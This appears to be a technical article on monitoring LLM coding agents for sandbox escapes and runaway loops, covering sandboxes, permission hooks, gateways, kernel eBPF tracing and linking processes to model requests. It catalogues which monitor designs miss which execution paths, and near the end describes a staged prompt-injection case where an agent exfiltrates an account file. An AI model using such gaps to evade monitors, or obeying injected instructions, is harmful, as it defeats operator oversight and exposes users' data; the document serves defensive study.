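# Detecting unsandboxed shell execution and runaway loops in LLM agent runtimes

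## Agent runtimes, sandboxes and the two failures

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) selects actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text. The software performs the action specified in that text, such as running a shell command, and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next action. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are a widespread kind that write and repair programs. They can run commands on a developer's machine with that developer's access to files and networks, and some settings let them do so without anyone approving each command.

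Operators of such systems have to watch for two failures. The first is a command running outside its sandbox, the enforced boundary on which files, network addresses and processes it can reach. The second is a loop in which the agent keeps acting and receiving results, which costs money, without getting closer to finishing the task. Either failure can occur without an error message, so operators need monitors, which are programs that record what the agent does and raise an alarm when the record shows either failure.

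### The agent loop

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software that sends the model prompts, carries out its requests and returns the results. (Programs that score agents on benchmarks are also called harnesses, but they wrap a whole agent and are not covered here.) An agent runtime is the harness together with the processes, containers and machine on which the agent's actions take effect.

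A harness can be very small. The core of mini-SWE-agent, a research system of about a hundred lines of Python, is a `while` loop that checks its limits, sends the message history to the model, runs the commands in the reply and adds their output to the history. Commercial harnesses add much more, including permission systems and parallel execution, but Barbaste and colleagues found variations of this cycle, called the agent loop, in all eleven systems.

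In a simple example of the loop, a user asks a coding agent to fix a date-parsing function that fails one of its tests in a small Python project. The agent reads the test and the function, edits the function, and runs `pytest tests/test_dates.py`. The test fails again with a different message. The agent makes a second edit and reruns the command, the test passes, and the agent reports that the repair is complete. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides such work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, recorded coding agents at work and found a similar order, with file reads early, shell commands peaking later and edits spread across the whole run.

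The test command takes several steps to get from the model to the machine and back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces these steps for Codex. The prompt defines each tool available to the model, including a shell tool that takes a command, a working directory and a timeout. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. Before anything runs, the model requests the test run with a short structured record containing the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier for the call.

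The harness parses the record and checks it against its permission rules, and may pause to prompt the user for approval. If the command is allowed, the harness requests a new process from the operating system, in a sandbox if one is enabled. That process runs `pytest`, which may start further processes. The harness collects their output and waits for the exit code, which is zero if the program succeeds and nonzero if it fails. It then appends the output to the conversation under the same identifier and sends the conversation back to the model. The loop ends when a response contains a message and no tool call.

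The model receives little information about what happened on the machine. OpenAI's sample code for a shell tool turns a non-zero exit code into one line of text saying that the command failed. OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide for developers who build such a loop themselves, leaves running commands entirely to the developer's code and strongly recommends sandboxing it.

### Sandboxes and permissions

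*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies sandboxes by where the boundary lies. With operating-system restrictions, a command runs on the ordinary system, but the kernel, the core of the operating system, blocks access beyond a set policy. Seatbelt does this on macOS, and Landlock and bubblewrap do it on Linux. A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the process list, but those processes still share the host's kernel. A single kernel vulnerability is therefore enough for an escape, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026). A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel, so code inside it would have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host.

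Even a strong sandbox does little to restrict anything that runs outside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares what each option for Claude Code encloses. The built-in sandbox encloses only shell commands and the processes they start. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine also encloses its file tools and helper programs.

Harnesses usually offer both a sandbox and a permission system, which are distinct. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox mode, which determines what a command can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. Anthropic explains that Claude Code evaluates permissions before a command runs, largely from the command's text, whereas the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process. In the date example, a permission rule that allows `pytest` approves the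 command by name, but what the process then does depends on project code that the agent has just edited, and only the sandbox limits what that code can do.

### Unsandboxed execution

Unsandboxed execution occurs when a process started on the agent's behalf runs without the sandbox the operator intended. The definition includes the operator's intention because a process without its own sandbox is not always a fault. OpenAI advises people who run Codex in a container that cannot support Codex's own sandbox to turn that sandbox off and rely on the container. On a laptop, the same setting leaves no boundary. Pi, one of the harnesses in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, deliberately ships without a sandbox because, according to its documentation, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Detecting a missing boundary therefore requires knowing which boundary should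 be there.

An agent may run without a sandbox from the start. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and unavailable on native Windows. Even when it is enabled, commands run without it if a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, unless the operator has also set Claude Code to exit in those cases. A developer could enable the sandbox, move the date project to a new Linux machine that lacks bubblewrap, and have every later `pytest` run with the developer's full access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* notes that Codex shows a warning at startup when bubblewrap is missing, but users can overlook it.

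A setting or an approval can also exempt a command from a working sandbox. Some tools cannot run inside a sandbox, so harnesses provide exceptions. Codex has rules that let commands with a given prefix run outside the sandbox. Claude Code accepts a list of excluded commands, and it can also retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. Depending on the permission mode, a person approves the retry, a classifier model evaluates it, the harness refuses it, or it runs without a prompt. According to Anthropic, a rule that allows a command also approves an unsandboxed retry of that command, so a developer who wrote the rule to avoid repeated prompts may have approved more than they intended. Someone authorised each of these exemptions, but a monitor still has to determine whether the authorisation covered the specific command on that occasion.

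Finally, the shell command may stay inside its sandbox while the effect occurs through another process. Claude Code's file tools run outside the sandbox, as do its hooks (commands that the harness runs at set moments) and its local MCP servers, which are separate programs that supply extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. Bolin describes a similar division in Codex, whose sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own limits. A background service that was already running can also do the work on request. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), which catalogues the paths by which agents' actions take effect, notes that the process responsible is then outside the harness's process tree, the chain of parent and child processes that leads back to the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states the general condition that sandboxing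 works only if it mediates all relevant effects. Confirming that every shell command is confined therefore does not rule this case out.

### Runaway loops

A runaway loop is an agent loop that keeps spending or acting without progress and without an effective stopping limit. Agents normally work by repeating steps, so repetition alone does not make a loop a runaway. Zheng and colleagues call three or more consecutive shell calls that run the same test command a retry group, and they found these groups to be common in ordinary repair work. Ten runs of `pytest` may be part of a slow but sound repair if each edit to the date function changes the error message, but if `pytest` reports the same missing package every time while the agent keeps rewriting that function, the agent is stuck. If a turn limit then ends the run, the agent has wasted money, but the loop is not a runaway because the limit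 stopped it.

An infinite loop in ordinary program code is a separate fault. If the edited date function contains a `while` statement that never exits, `pytest` hangs. The record shows one tool call and one unfinished process, and a timeout on the command stops it. In a runaway agent loop, every command can finish within its timeout, but the whole cycle repeats, and each pass adds the cost of another model call on a longer conversation.

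The exit condition also differs. A programmer can inspect the condition of a `while` statement and often prove that it will become false. No such proof is available for an agent loop, which normally ends when the model produces a response without a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a turn-based loop stops when Claude judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context.

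*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound. In one of its cases, from a project named Bisheng, a function calls the model again for as long as the model's reply requests a web search, and it adds each reply to the message history. Normally the model stops requesting searches and the function returns. But no call cap or timeout covers the path, so the exit depends on the model's output alone. A limit elsewhere in the program would not have helped, because a bound counts as effective only if it covers the path that repeats.

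Hou and colleagues consider only faults visible in source code and exclude agents that fail to progress because of how they interpret the task, such as one that misreads an error message. The broader definition of a runaway loop includes those agents when no effective limit applies to them. Applying it therefore requires evidence of both a missing limit, which an operator can find in the code or configuration before the agent starts, and a lack of progress, which appears only while the agent runs.

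### Why the two are watched together

Both failures appear in the same record of tool calls and processes. An unsandboxed command appears as a process that has the wrong restrictions or runs in the wrong place, and a runaway loop appears as a repeating sequence of calls and processes. An operator who collects this record to detect one failure already has much of the evidence needed to detect the other.

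The harness's own report of the outcome does not reliably show either failure. `pytest` returns zero when the tests pass, inside a sandbox or outside it. Codex can export a log event for each tool result, which according to OpenAI contains the duration, a success field and a snippet of the output. A separate event at the start of the conversation records the configured sandbox policy, but not the restrictions on a particular process that runs later. In a runaway loop, every read, edit and test run may succeed as a tool call while the task makes no progress. When the model writes a closing message, the harness treats the work as complete, whether or not the date test passes. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends using ordinary deterministic code to compare what the agent claims with the real state.

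One failure can also lead to the other. Suppose the failing test needed a database. According to Anthropic, most database drivers cannot connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to a permitted host, and the resulting error message looks like a network fault. An agent that treats it as a network fault could keep editing the connection code and rerunning the test, but no edit would help. It could also retry the test outside the sandbox, where it would pass. A monitor that checked only for repetition would record that retry as a recovery.

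### Preventing, detecting and stopping

Prevention stops an event before it happens, while detection establishes that it is happening or has happened. A harness that won't start without its sandbox prevents one form of unsandboxed execution, and a network filter prevents connections whether or not a monitor is running. Toyoda and colleagues measure the two separately. They count an action as checked if it crosses a point where a control can evaluate it, as prevented if a mechanism outside the control's policy blocks it, and as bypassed if neither happens. When a monitor reports nothing, the action may have been harmless, a filter may have blocked it, or it may never have passed the monitor.

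Stopping a running agent does not depend on detecting a problem. A turn limit takes effect at a fixed count, whether the agent is stuck or one edit away from success. If an operator kills only the `pytest` process, the harness passes the failure to the model as a tool result, and the agent may run the command again. If the operator ends the agent loop instead, background processes that the agent started may keep running. Linux can manage all of an agent's processes together as a control group. Zheng and colleagues describe freezing the group, which pauses every process until the group is unfrozen, and killing it, which terminates every process, including any that are starting at that moment. Killing and restarting an agent destroys its accumulated context, whereas freezing it gives a person time to investigate. Neither operation can restore deleted files or retract requests already sent from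 the machine.

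## Where a monitor can sit and which actions it can see

A monitor can report only on actions that pass the point where it sits. Agent runtimes offer four main observation points: a gateway between the harness and its tool servers, the harness's own permission check, a policy engine inside the harness process, and the operating-system kernel. They differ in how many actions pass through them and how much one can learn from their records. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a semantic gap, in which a rule and the point that enforces it lie at different levels of abstraction. For example, "Run only the project's tests" is a rule about purpose, but the kernel handles requests to open files and start programs.

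In the date-parsing example, suppose `pytest tests/test_dates.py` starts a second program that writes a file. The gateway records nothing, because the shell tool belongs to the harness and no tool server is involved. The permission check records the command line. The kernel can record both programs and the file write, but its record contains nothing about a date function or a repair.

### Gateways in front of tool servers

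A gateway is a proxy that receives the harness's requests to tool servers, applies rules to them and passes them on. The open-source project agentgateway does this for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to agentgateway's *MCP authorization*, its tool rules can read the tool's name, the server that will handle the call, and claims about the user from a verified login token, but not the call's arguments. A separate rule on the HTTP route can read the arguments and the session identifier, and the access log can also record the result. An operator who writes only tool rules therefore cannot allow some commands and block others when they go through the same command-running tool.

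Session identifiers matter for loop detection because a monitor has to group calls by run before it can count repeats. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed its session identifier, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also put the method and tool name in HTTP headers, where a gateway can read them without parsing the message. Each request still carries the client's name and version, but two runs of the same agent share those. For the gateway to tell the runs apart, an operator needs another marker, such as a separate credential for each run.

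Many tool calls never reach the network. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies a local transport in which the client (here, the harness) launches the tool server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. A gateway can monitor calls to these servers if the operator configures it to launch them and connects the harness to it. Shell commands and file edits that the harness performs with its own tools still bypass the gateway.

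### The harness's permission check

The permission check receives each tool call before the harness carries it out. Claude Code lets operators attach a hook here to inspect the call and block it if necessary. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* shows the record a hook receives before the shell command `npm test`. It contains the session, the current user prompt, the working directory, the permission mode, the tool name, the full command with its timeout, and an identifier for the call. Calls from a subagent also carry the subagent's identifier. Other hooks run after a call succeeds or fails. This is the most convenient of the four positions for detecting a runaway loop, because a monitor can count identical calls within a session and compare their results.

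A check on tool calls does not cover what a process does after it starts. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. The harness handles the request to run the script, but the commit runs without its own tool call.

If a hook times out or a mistyped path keeps it from starting, Claude Code by default lets the call continue through the normal permission process, although operators can choose to block it instead. The agent may therefore have been active during a gap in the hook's log.

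### Policy engines inside the harness process

A policy engine in the harness process is a library that the harness calls just before it runs a tool. The library receives the call's arguments as program values and compares them with written rules. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can run this way, and its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes it as application-layer middleware rather than operating-system isolation. The toolkit's log records what the agent attempted and whether the rules allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. The toolkit denies an action if an error occurs during rule evaluation, but allows every action if a developer forgets to load any rules. Its dashboard can still list the agent as governed when no rules are loaded.

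*Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that a wrapper inside an agent framework covers only the tools that developers remember to route through it. An automatic check of the source code can find some unwrapped calls, but not those that the program selects at runtime or those inside third-party libraries.

### The kernel

A kernel monitor receives system calls, which are a process's requests to the kernel to open a file, start a program or make a connection. It receives them whether they come from a tool, a script or a library. The monitor can read details of each event, such as the file path, the network endpoint and the process's ancestry. It does not receive the prompt, tool name or session, and it also receives calls from processes unrelated to the agent.

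In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in which one process influenced another through a file. Their kernel monitor rebuilt the chain between the processes, which was missing from the application's own trace. The monitor is not designed to recover what the model intended.

A monitor in the kernel does not see every kernel event. Zheng, Wu and colleagues promise only that ActPlane, their kernel-level policy system, checks each event that reaches one of its configured hooks, and they leave file contents out of scope. Encryption also hides most network content at this level. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore combines system-call checks with a proxy that decrypts web requests and recovers their method, address and body. For other connections through the proxy, it recovers only the destination host and port.

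A monitor can also sit outside the agent's machine. *Kairos* (2026) runs the agent in a microVM that can reach the working directory, the network and the user only through a monitor on the host. The monitor receives a tool call and a script that the agent wrote as the same kind of event. This suits rules about effects, but a detector that counts repeated tool calls would still need the harness's record.

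### Fifteen paths and eight designs

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure these differences. They listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect and eight designs, each combining a monitor's position with the routing and blocking around it. The baseline is a harness with no control. Three designs use a gateway: one covers only HTTP tool servers, one adds a network filter against direct outbound connections, and one also routes local tool servers through the gateway. Three more are inside the harness: its permission check, that check combined with a gateway, and an in-process policy engine. The last is in the kernel.

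Toyoda and colleagues classified each pair of path and design as checked, prevented or bypassed, based on how the parts connect. In these designs, only the network filter prevents anything. "Checked" means only that the control can evaluate the action, and a badly written rule can still allow a harmful one.

The table gives the derived outcomes. It omits the bare harness, for which every path is bypassed, and combines the three in-harness designs in one column because their outcomes are identical. "Depends" marks cases where the outcome depends on how an operator connects the parts.

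| Path | HTTP gateway | Gateway and network filter | Gateway for all tool servers, and filter | Inside the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that acts only in the harness's memory | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
| Direct operation by the harness process | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Subprocess, such as a shell command | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
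| Direct network connection | bypassed | prevented | prevented | bypassed | checked |
| Request to a local intermediary service | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Tool-server call over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool-server call over standard input and output | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool-server call over another local channel | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
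| Tool whose own code calls a tool server | depends | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Delegation to a subagent | depends | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Job for a daemon or scheduler | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
| Process that outlives its tool call | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Effect of model output without a tool call | bypassed | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
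| Protocol request other than a tool call | depends | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Request from a tool server to the harness | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |

A plain HTTP gateway checks one path unconditionally, a gateway for all tool servers checks three, the designs inside the harness check five, and a monitor in the kernel checks 13. The kernel monitor misses tools that act only in memory, and it catches a scheduled job only if the job reaches a monitored hook when it runs.

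Every monitor design short of the kernel level misses five paths: direct operations by the harness process, requests to local intermediaries, scheduled jobs, processes that outlive their tool call, and requests from tool servers. Ordinary subprocesses are not on this list because they finish within their tool call, so the check on that call covers them. A background process keeps acting after the check ends, and a scheduled job runs even later, outside the harness's process tree.

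These counts cover kinds of path and don't measure how much of an agent's activity uses each one. The list of paths has not been proven complete. Toyoda and colleagues compiled it from real harnesses, in discussion with two AI models. *Governed MCP* (2026) counts paths in an operating system with a tool gateway built into its kernel. It reports 59 paths, 43 of which the gateway mediated, and withdraws an earlier claim of full mediation over 123 paths. Percentages from the two lists are not comparable because each list divides paths differently.

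The July 2026 protocol change also makes one row of the table out of date for tool servers that follow the new version. These servers no longer send requests to the harness. A server that needs an answer from the user indicates this in its reply, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Over HTTP, both messages pass through any gateway that carries ordinary tool calls. The bypass remains for software that uses older versions.

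### What the test runs found

Toyoda and colleagues then tested each design by replaying a fixed workload of 15 actions through a real harness, Pi. They used no model, so every run attempted the same actions. Before each run, they issued an action that the control had to deny, and they started the run only after the denial appeared in the control's log. Without this check, actions that got through while a control was still starting would have been wrongly counted as bypasses.

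Toyoda and colleagues compared each tested control's log with the record from a separate sensor, Tracee, which captured kernel events through eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. They treated Tracee's record as the ground truth and counted a denial only if that record contained no trace of the denied action.

The gateway, a module of Microsoft's toolkit, checked only tool calls over HTTP. Adding the network filter blocked the two direct network actions, and routing local servers through the gateway let it check the remaining tool calls. Pi's permission check, with or without a gateway, and its in-process policy engine each checked all seven tool-server calls in the workload. None of these controls evaluated the other eight actions (file writes, process starts, credential access and direct connections), which all took effect.

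At the kernel, ActPlane also checked seven actions. It allowed six and denied one, a process it killed at startup. It missed eight: all seven tool-server calls and one direct network action of a type it had no hook for. The derived table marks all of those paths as checked from the kernel, so ActPlane checked far fewer actions than its position allows. Toyoda and colleagues therefore treat 13 of 15 as an upper bound and attribute the shortfall to ActPlane's hooks. An operator choosing a kernel monitor learns more from its list of hooks than from its position.

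The HTTP gateway produced the same counts with a second harness, OpenClaw, and the gateway designs produced the same counts on two processor architectures. This suggests that the gateway results do not depend on one setup. The kernel result comes from only one control on one kind of machine.

### Why the process starts went unchecked

The table seems inconsistent with the runs on subprocesses. It lists every design inside the harness as checking them, but in the runs all three missed the workload's process starts.

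The workload used only four of the 15 paths: tool-server calls over HTTP, tool-server calls over standard input and output, direct network connections, and direct operations by the harness process. Starting a process is neither a tool-server call nor a network connection, so the process starts must have been direct operations. The harness process started the programs itself, without going through the dispatcher, where the permission check sits. The table predicts a bypass for that path, and a bypass occurred in the runs. Toyoda and colleagues do not state this explicitly, and their description of the path mentions only files and sockets, so a reader could easily mistake the process starts for ordinary subprocesses.

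The tests therefore did not cover the ordinary route for a shell command, in which the model requests the command and the harness starts it as a subprocess. This route matters most for detecting unsandboxed commands. The claim that a permission check covers it is supported by the derivation and by documentation such as Anthropic's record for `npm test`. For background processes, scheduled jobs and the other untested paths, the only support is the derivation.

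The row for direct operations also needs care with Claude Code's file-editing tools, because the permission check receives their requests, although it does not observe the resulting file operations. Anthropic's reference shows hooks that match these tools by name, and such a hook can run before the edit. Toyoda and colleagues, however, give Claude Code's file-reading and editing tools as an example of operations that bypass the permission check.

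### Combining observation points

Adding a gateway to the permission check did not increase the number of actions checked, because both designs checked the same seven. The gateway did add a second record of the HTTP calls, which contained the request as sent and its headers, while the harness recorded the session and tool. Similarly, in the derived table, the five paths that the harness already checks include all three that a gateway can check unconditionally. The five paths that escape each design below the kernel also escape any combination of those designs.

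This result has two qualifications. First, a network filter does affect direct connections, but it blocks them rather than checking them. Second, the table is inconsistent about two paths, a tool whose code calls a tool server and a protocol request other than a tool call. It lists both as possibly checked by a gateway, depending on the wiring, but marks them as bypassed when the design adds a permission check, although the same gateway is still in place. An operator who combines the gateway with the permission check might therefore gain some coverage on those paths.

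Harness and kernel controls cover different actions. In separate test runs, the permission check with a gateway checked the seven tool-server calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, for a combined 14 of 15. Toyoda and colleagues did not test the two controls together. In the derived table, the two positions together cover 14 of the 15 paths unconditionally, and coverage of scheduled jobs, the remaining path, depends on the hooks.

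The harness and the kernel also record different facts about the same action. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) observes that a shell command in an agent's trace does not prove that the process ran, and that a kernel trace does not show which agent action caused a process. To detect unsandboxed execution, an operator needs the harness's record of what the agent requested and which exemptions applied, and the kernel's record of what ran. For a runaway loop, the harness shows the repeated calls and their results, while the kernel can show whether the repetitions change any files. If the tools in the loop act only in memory, the kernel does not record what they do.

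A proxy that carries only model requests can help with runaway loops too, because it handles every model call routed through it, and a loop's cost comes from its model calls. Toyoda and colleagues group such proxies with the bare harness because the proxies check none of the 15 paths.

*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes to connect the two levels before a tool starts. Its harness-level check evaluates the request and produces a list of permitted system calls, which the kernel enforces on the tool's process and its descendants. A monitor that only observes has to match the records from the two levels afterwards. Wong and Chen warn against matching them by time alone, because when several agents are active at once, the monitor can attribute one agent's file change to another.

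## Recording processes in the kernel and linking them to the model's requests

To establish that a particular tool call led to a particular process, a monitor has to join the harness's record of the request to the kernel's record of what ran. In the date-parsing example, a correct join would list every program that a single `pytest` call started, including those missing from the harness's log.

### How eBPF captures an event

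With eBPF, an administrator loads a small program into the running Linux kernel and attaches it to a hook, such as the point where a process starts a new program. The kernel then runs the eBPF program each time that event occurs. A faulty program inside the kernel could crash the machine, so a verifier checks each eBPF program before it loads. According to Cui and colleagues, the verifier rejects a program unless it can establish, among other things, that control flow is bounded and memory accesses are valid. Loading a program also requires elevated privileges.

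eBPF programs keep data between events in maps, which are tables inside the kernel. They send their records to an ordinary monitoring program through a ring buffer, a queue of fixed size. The agent's system call doesn't wait for the monitoring program to read the record.

### Building the process tree

Linux usually starts a program in two steps. A fork creates a new process with its own process ID (PID), and an exec replaces the program running in that process with another. A monitor needs both events, because the fork shows which process is the parent and the exec shows which program the child runs.

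A lineage filter uses these events to separate the agent's activity from everything else on the machine. The monitor first puts the harness's PID in a map. At each fork, an eBPF program adds the child's PID if the parent's is already in the map. An exec doesn't change the PID, so the process stays in the map. When a process opens a file, another eBPF program discards the event unless the process's PID is in the map.

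*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) filters processes by lineage rather than by program name because an agent can use any program it finds. A filter for `git` alone, for example, misses an agent that gets the same result with `curl` and a shell.

The tree is complete only if recording starts before the agent does. One way to ensure this is to launch the agent paused, as the `record` command does in eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.13* (2026), a release of the AgentSight software. The command then attaches the probes, waits 250 milliseconds and lets the agent continue. For processes that are already running, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.14* (2026) can start its process monitor with a list of their PIDs.

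Other hooks, on the system calls that open files and make connections, record the file and network events. Each event carries a PID, so the monitor can link it to a process in the tree. A hook at the start of a system call records an attempt, which the kernel may still refuse. Cui and colleagues instead place their file hooks at the return of the call and count a write only if it transferred data. A sandbox monitor benefits from both kinds of hook, because a refused attempt is evidence that the sandbox's restrictions worked.

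Linux reuses PIDs, so a monitor that identifies processes by PID alone can record two unrelated processes as one on a long-running machine. *issue 02 linux agent process events*, from the howtech newsletter on building such monitors, identifies each process by the combination of the machine's boot identifier, the PID and the start time.

### What one record contains

Suppose the harness has PID 4100 and its `pytest` process has PID 4210. The exec record for 4210 contains the time, the process and its parent, the program's path, its arguments (`pytest tests/test_dates.py`) and its working directory. *Process execution*, part of the documentation for the general kernel monitor Tetragon, lists similar fields, plus the pod and labels when the process runs under Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. The ChromeOS kernel code in Google's *process bpf* also stores the process's namespaces,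 which determine a container's view of the system.

The exit status arrives in a separate exit event, because the program has not run yet when the exec record is made. An example in Tetragon's *Execution Monitoring* shows a `curl` command as one event when it starts and another when it ends with code 60. The monitor pairs the two events by process identity. If a process has no exit event, either it is still running or the monitor lost the event.

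### Reading the model's traffic

AgentSight was the first detailed design for linking kernel process records to the model's requests. Zheng, Yu and colleagues call the method boundary tracing because it observes the agent at its two outer boundaries, the kernel and the network connection to the model. It leaves the harness unchanged.

The connection to the model uses TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, so a monitor on the network would capture only ciphertext. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the encryption library's send and receive functions, where it can read requests before the library encrypts them and responses after the library decrypts them. A model's response usually arrives in many small pieces, which AgentSight reassembles. The probe runs in the context of the process that called the library, so AgentSight also identifies which harness received the response.

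The probe has to be attached to the right copy of the library. According to the documentation for eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight* version 1.0.29, Claude Code and programs built on Node.js carry the library inside their own executables, so a probe on the system's copy captures nothing from them. The `record` command finds the executable and attaches the probe there. This doesn't work for the code editor Cursor, whose traffic uses a format that AgentSight does not parse, so AgentSight reads Cursor's saved session files instead.

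The 2026 releases turned the research system into commands for daily use. `top` shows live sessions, `record` starts and traces one agent, `monitor` runs in the background and `report` queries saved runs. According to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.25*, a trace contains commands with their arguments, working directory, exit status and duration, along with file changes, network destinations, prompts and responses. The probes need root privileges, but the agent that `record` starts runs as the ordinary user.

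### Joining a test run to its request

The 2025 design joins the two streams with three signals. Process lineage links a process to the harness it descends from. Temporal proximity links a response to actions that follow within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Argument matching links a response to later system calls whose arguments contain file names, web addresses or commands from it.

The table applies these signals to a hypothetical run of the date test, in which `pytest` starts a helper program that writes a data file.

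| Time | Event | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Harness (4100) receives a response requesting `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | starting point |
| 10:00:00.040 | 4100 forks 4210 | lineage, time |
| 10:00:00.050 | 4210 executes `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | lineage, time, arguments |
| 10:00:01.900 | 4210 forks 4215, which executes `make_fixtures.py` | lineage |
| 10:00:02.100 | 4215 writes `tests/data/dates.csv` | lineage |
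| 10:00:02.600 | 4210 exits with status 1 | lineage |
| 10:00:02.650 | 4100 sends the test output to the model | same harness, content of the message |

All three signals link the start of `pytest` to the request. The helper program starts almost two seconds after the response, well outside the time window, and its name does not appear in the response, so only its descent from process 4210 links it to the request. The time window is therefore most useful for finding the first process of a tool call, and lineage is needed to link everything that process starts to the request.

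The time window can miss even the first process. If the harness asks for approval and the developer takes ten seconds to answer, `pytest` starts long after the response. A monitor that required all three signals would not link this process to the request, although its parent and arguments match. When one response requests two commands at once, both processes descend from the same harness and start within the same window, so the monitor has to tell them apart by their arguments.

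Zheng, Yu and colleagues state that the signals together establish the causal link definitively. Their tests do not support so strong a claim because the researchers did not count wrong or missing links. They also give no rule for cases in which the signals disagree. The documentation for version 1.0.29 says that the software correlates model traffic with process and file events but does not specify the rule it uses.

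### Two agents on one machine

Suppose a second agent, with PID 4300, is working on the same project and receives a response at 10:00:00.020 that requests the same test. When 4210 executes `pytest` at 10:00:00.050, both responses fall within the window and contain the same arguments. Lineage shows which response to link to the execution, because 4210 is a child of 4100.

Now suppose the project runs its tests through a server that was already running. Each agent's command sends the server a request, and the server starts one `pytest` process at 10:00:00.180 and another at 10:00:00.210. Both processes are children of the server, so the monitor can't trace them to an agent by lineage, and their start times and arguments fit either agent. Unless the server logs which client requested each run, the monitor can only list both agents as candidates for each process. If the monitor's kernel filter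 kept only the agents' descendants, it discarded both test processes, leaving no record of them to link to the model's requests.

A similar ambiguity arises when a monitor matches processes to the session files that harnesses save. eunomia-bpf's *agent-session 0.3.3* (2026), a library for this purpose, assigns a match a confidence of 0.95 if eBPF captured the process using the session file, 0.90 if the file is among the process's open files, and 0.70 if an earlier match still holds. Without any of these, it looks for a process of the same kind of agent in the same working directory, pairs the session and process closest in time, and assigns 0.55. These values are constants in the code, not measured accuracy.

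The last rule can match two agents' sessions to each other's processes. Suppose agent A started at 9:50:00 and agent B at 9:58:00, both in the same directory. A is waiting for a slow test and wrote its last message at 9:59:30, while B wrote its last message at 10:00:00. The rule compares each session's last message with each process's start time and matches the closest pair first. The library therefore assigns A's session to B's process, because they are only 90 seconds apart, and B's session to A's process. An operator who stopped the process listed under A's session would stop B.

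Agents can also start other agents. openEuler's *AcTrail*, a second system that links process trees to model requests, records these launches. In one documented example, a process launches Claude Code as a command. Once the new process sends its own model request, AcTrail treats it as an agent and records a link from the launcher to the new agent. Without this link, a monitor could attribute the second agent's commands to the first agent's model.

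Subagents that share one harness process are harder to separate, because the lineage of every command leads back to the same PID. Zheng, Yu and colleagues traced six Claude Code subagents working on one software project and obtained 3,153 events after correlation. They identified delays caused by agents competing for locked files, but they do not report whether the trace assigned each event to the right subagent. Those assignments could be checked against the subagent identifier that Claude Code passes to its hooks.

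### The prompt-injection demonstration

Prompt injection is an attack in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads while working. Zheng, Yu and colleagues staged one against a coding agent that was asked to download and build a C project. The project's documentation led the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent an outside server a system file that lists the machine's user accounts.

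AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, from the web page visit to the outgoing connection. Its correlation engine merged 521 events into 37. AgentSight then sent the merged trace to a second language model with instructions to act as a security analyst. The second model returned a high confidence score for an attack, with an explanation that the agent's actions were inconsistent with its stated goal.

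In this case, a kernel monitor alone would have recorded a file read and a connection, both of which also occur in ordinary work. Joining these events to the model traffic made them look suspicious, because the traffic included the stated goal of building a C project.

But this was a single demonstration. Zheng, Yu and colleagues do not report testing the second model on a set of harmless builds to count false alarms, or on a series of attacks to count misses, so the case yields no error rate. Shortening the trace from 521 events to 37 does not establish that every merge was correct. The paper also describes a single case of an agent stuck in a loop of failed searches.

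### Where attribution breaks

Work that an agent hands to a daemon (a background service) or a scheduler leaves the agent's process tree, as in the test-server example. Agent-Warden, the system built by Cui and colleagues, recovers part of the link to the agent by marking files as well as processes. A child process inherits its parent's mark, and a parent becomes marked when a marked child exits. A marked process marks any regular file it writes, and an unmarked process that reads a marked file becomes marked.

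Cui and colleagues ran their test of influence through a file 30 times for each combination of two ways of storing the marks and two processor types. They recovered the expected chain every time, even though the script renamed the file before the second process read it. In one recorded workload, a separate service tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent had finished, and Agent-Warden still linked the attempt to the agent.

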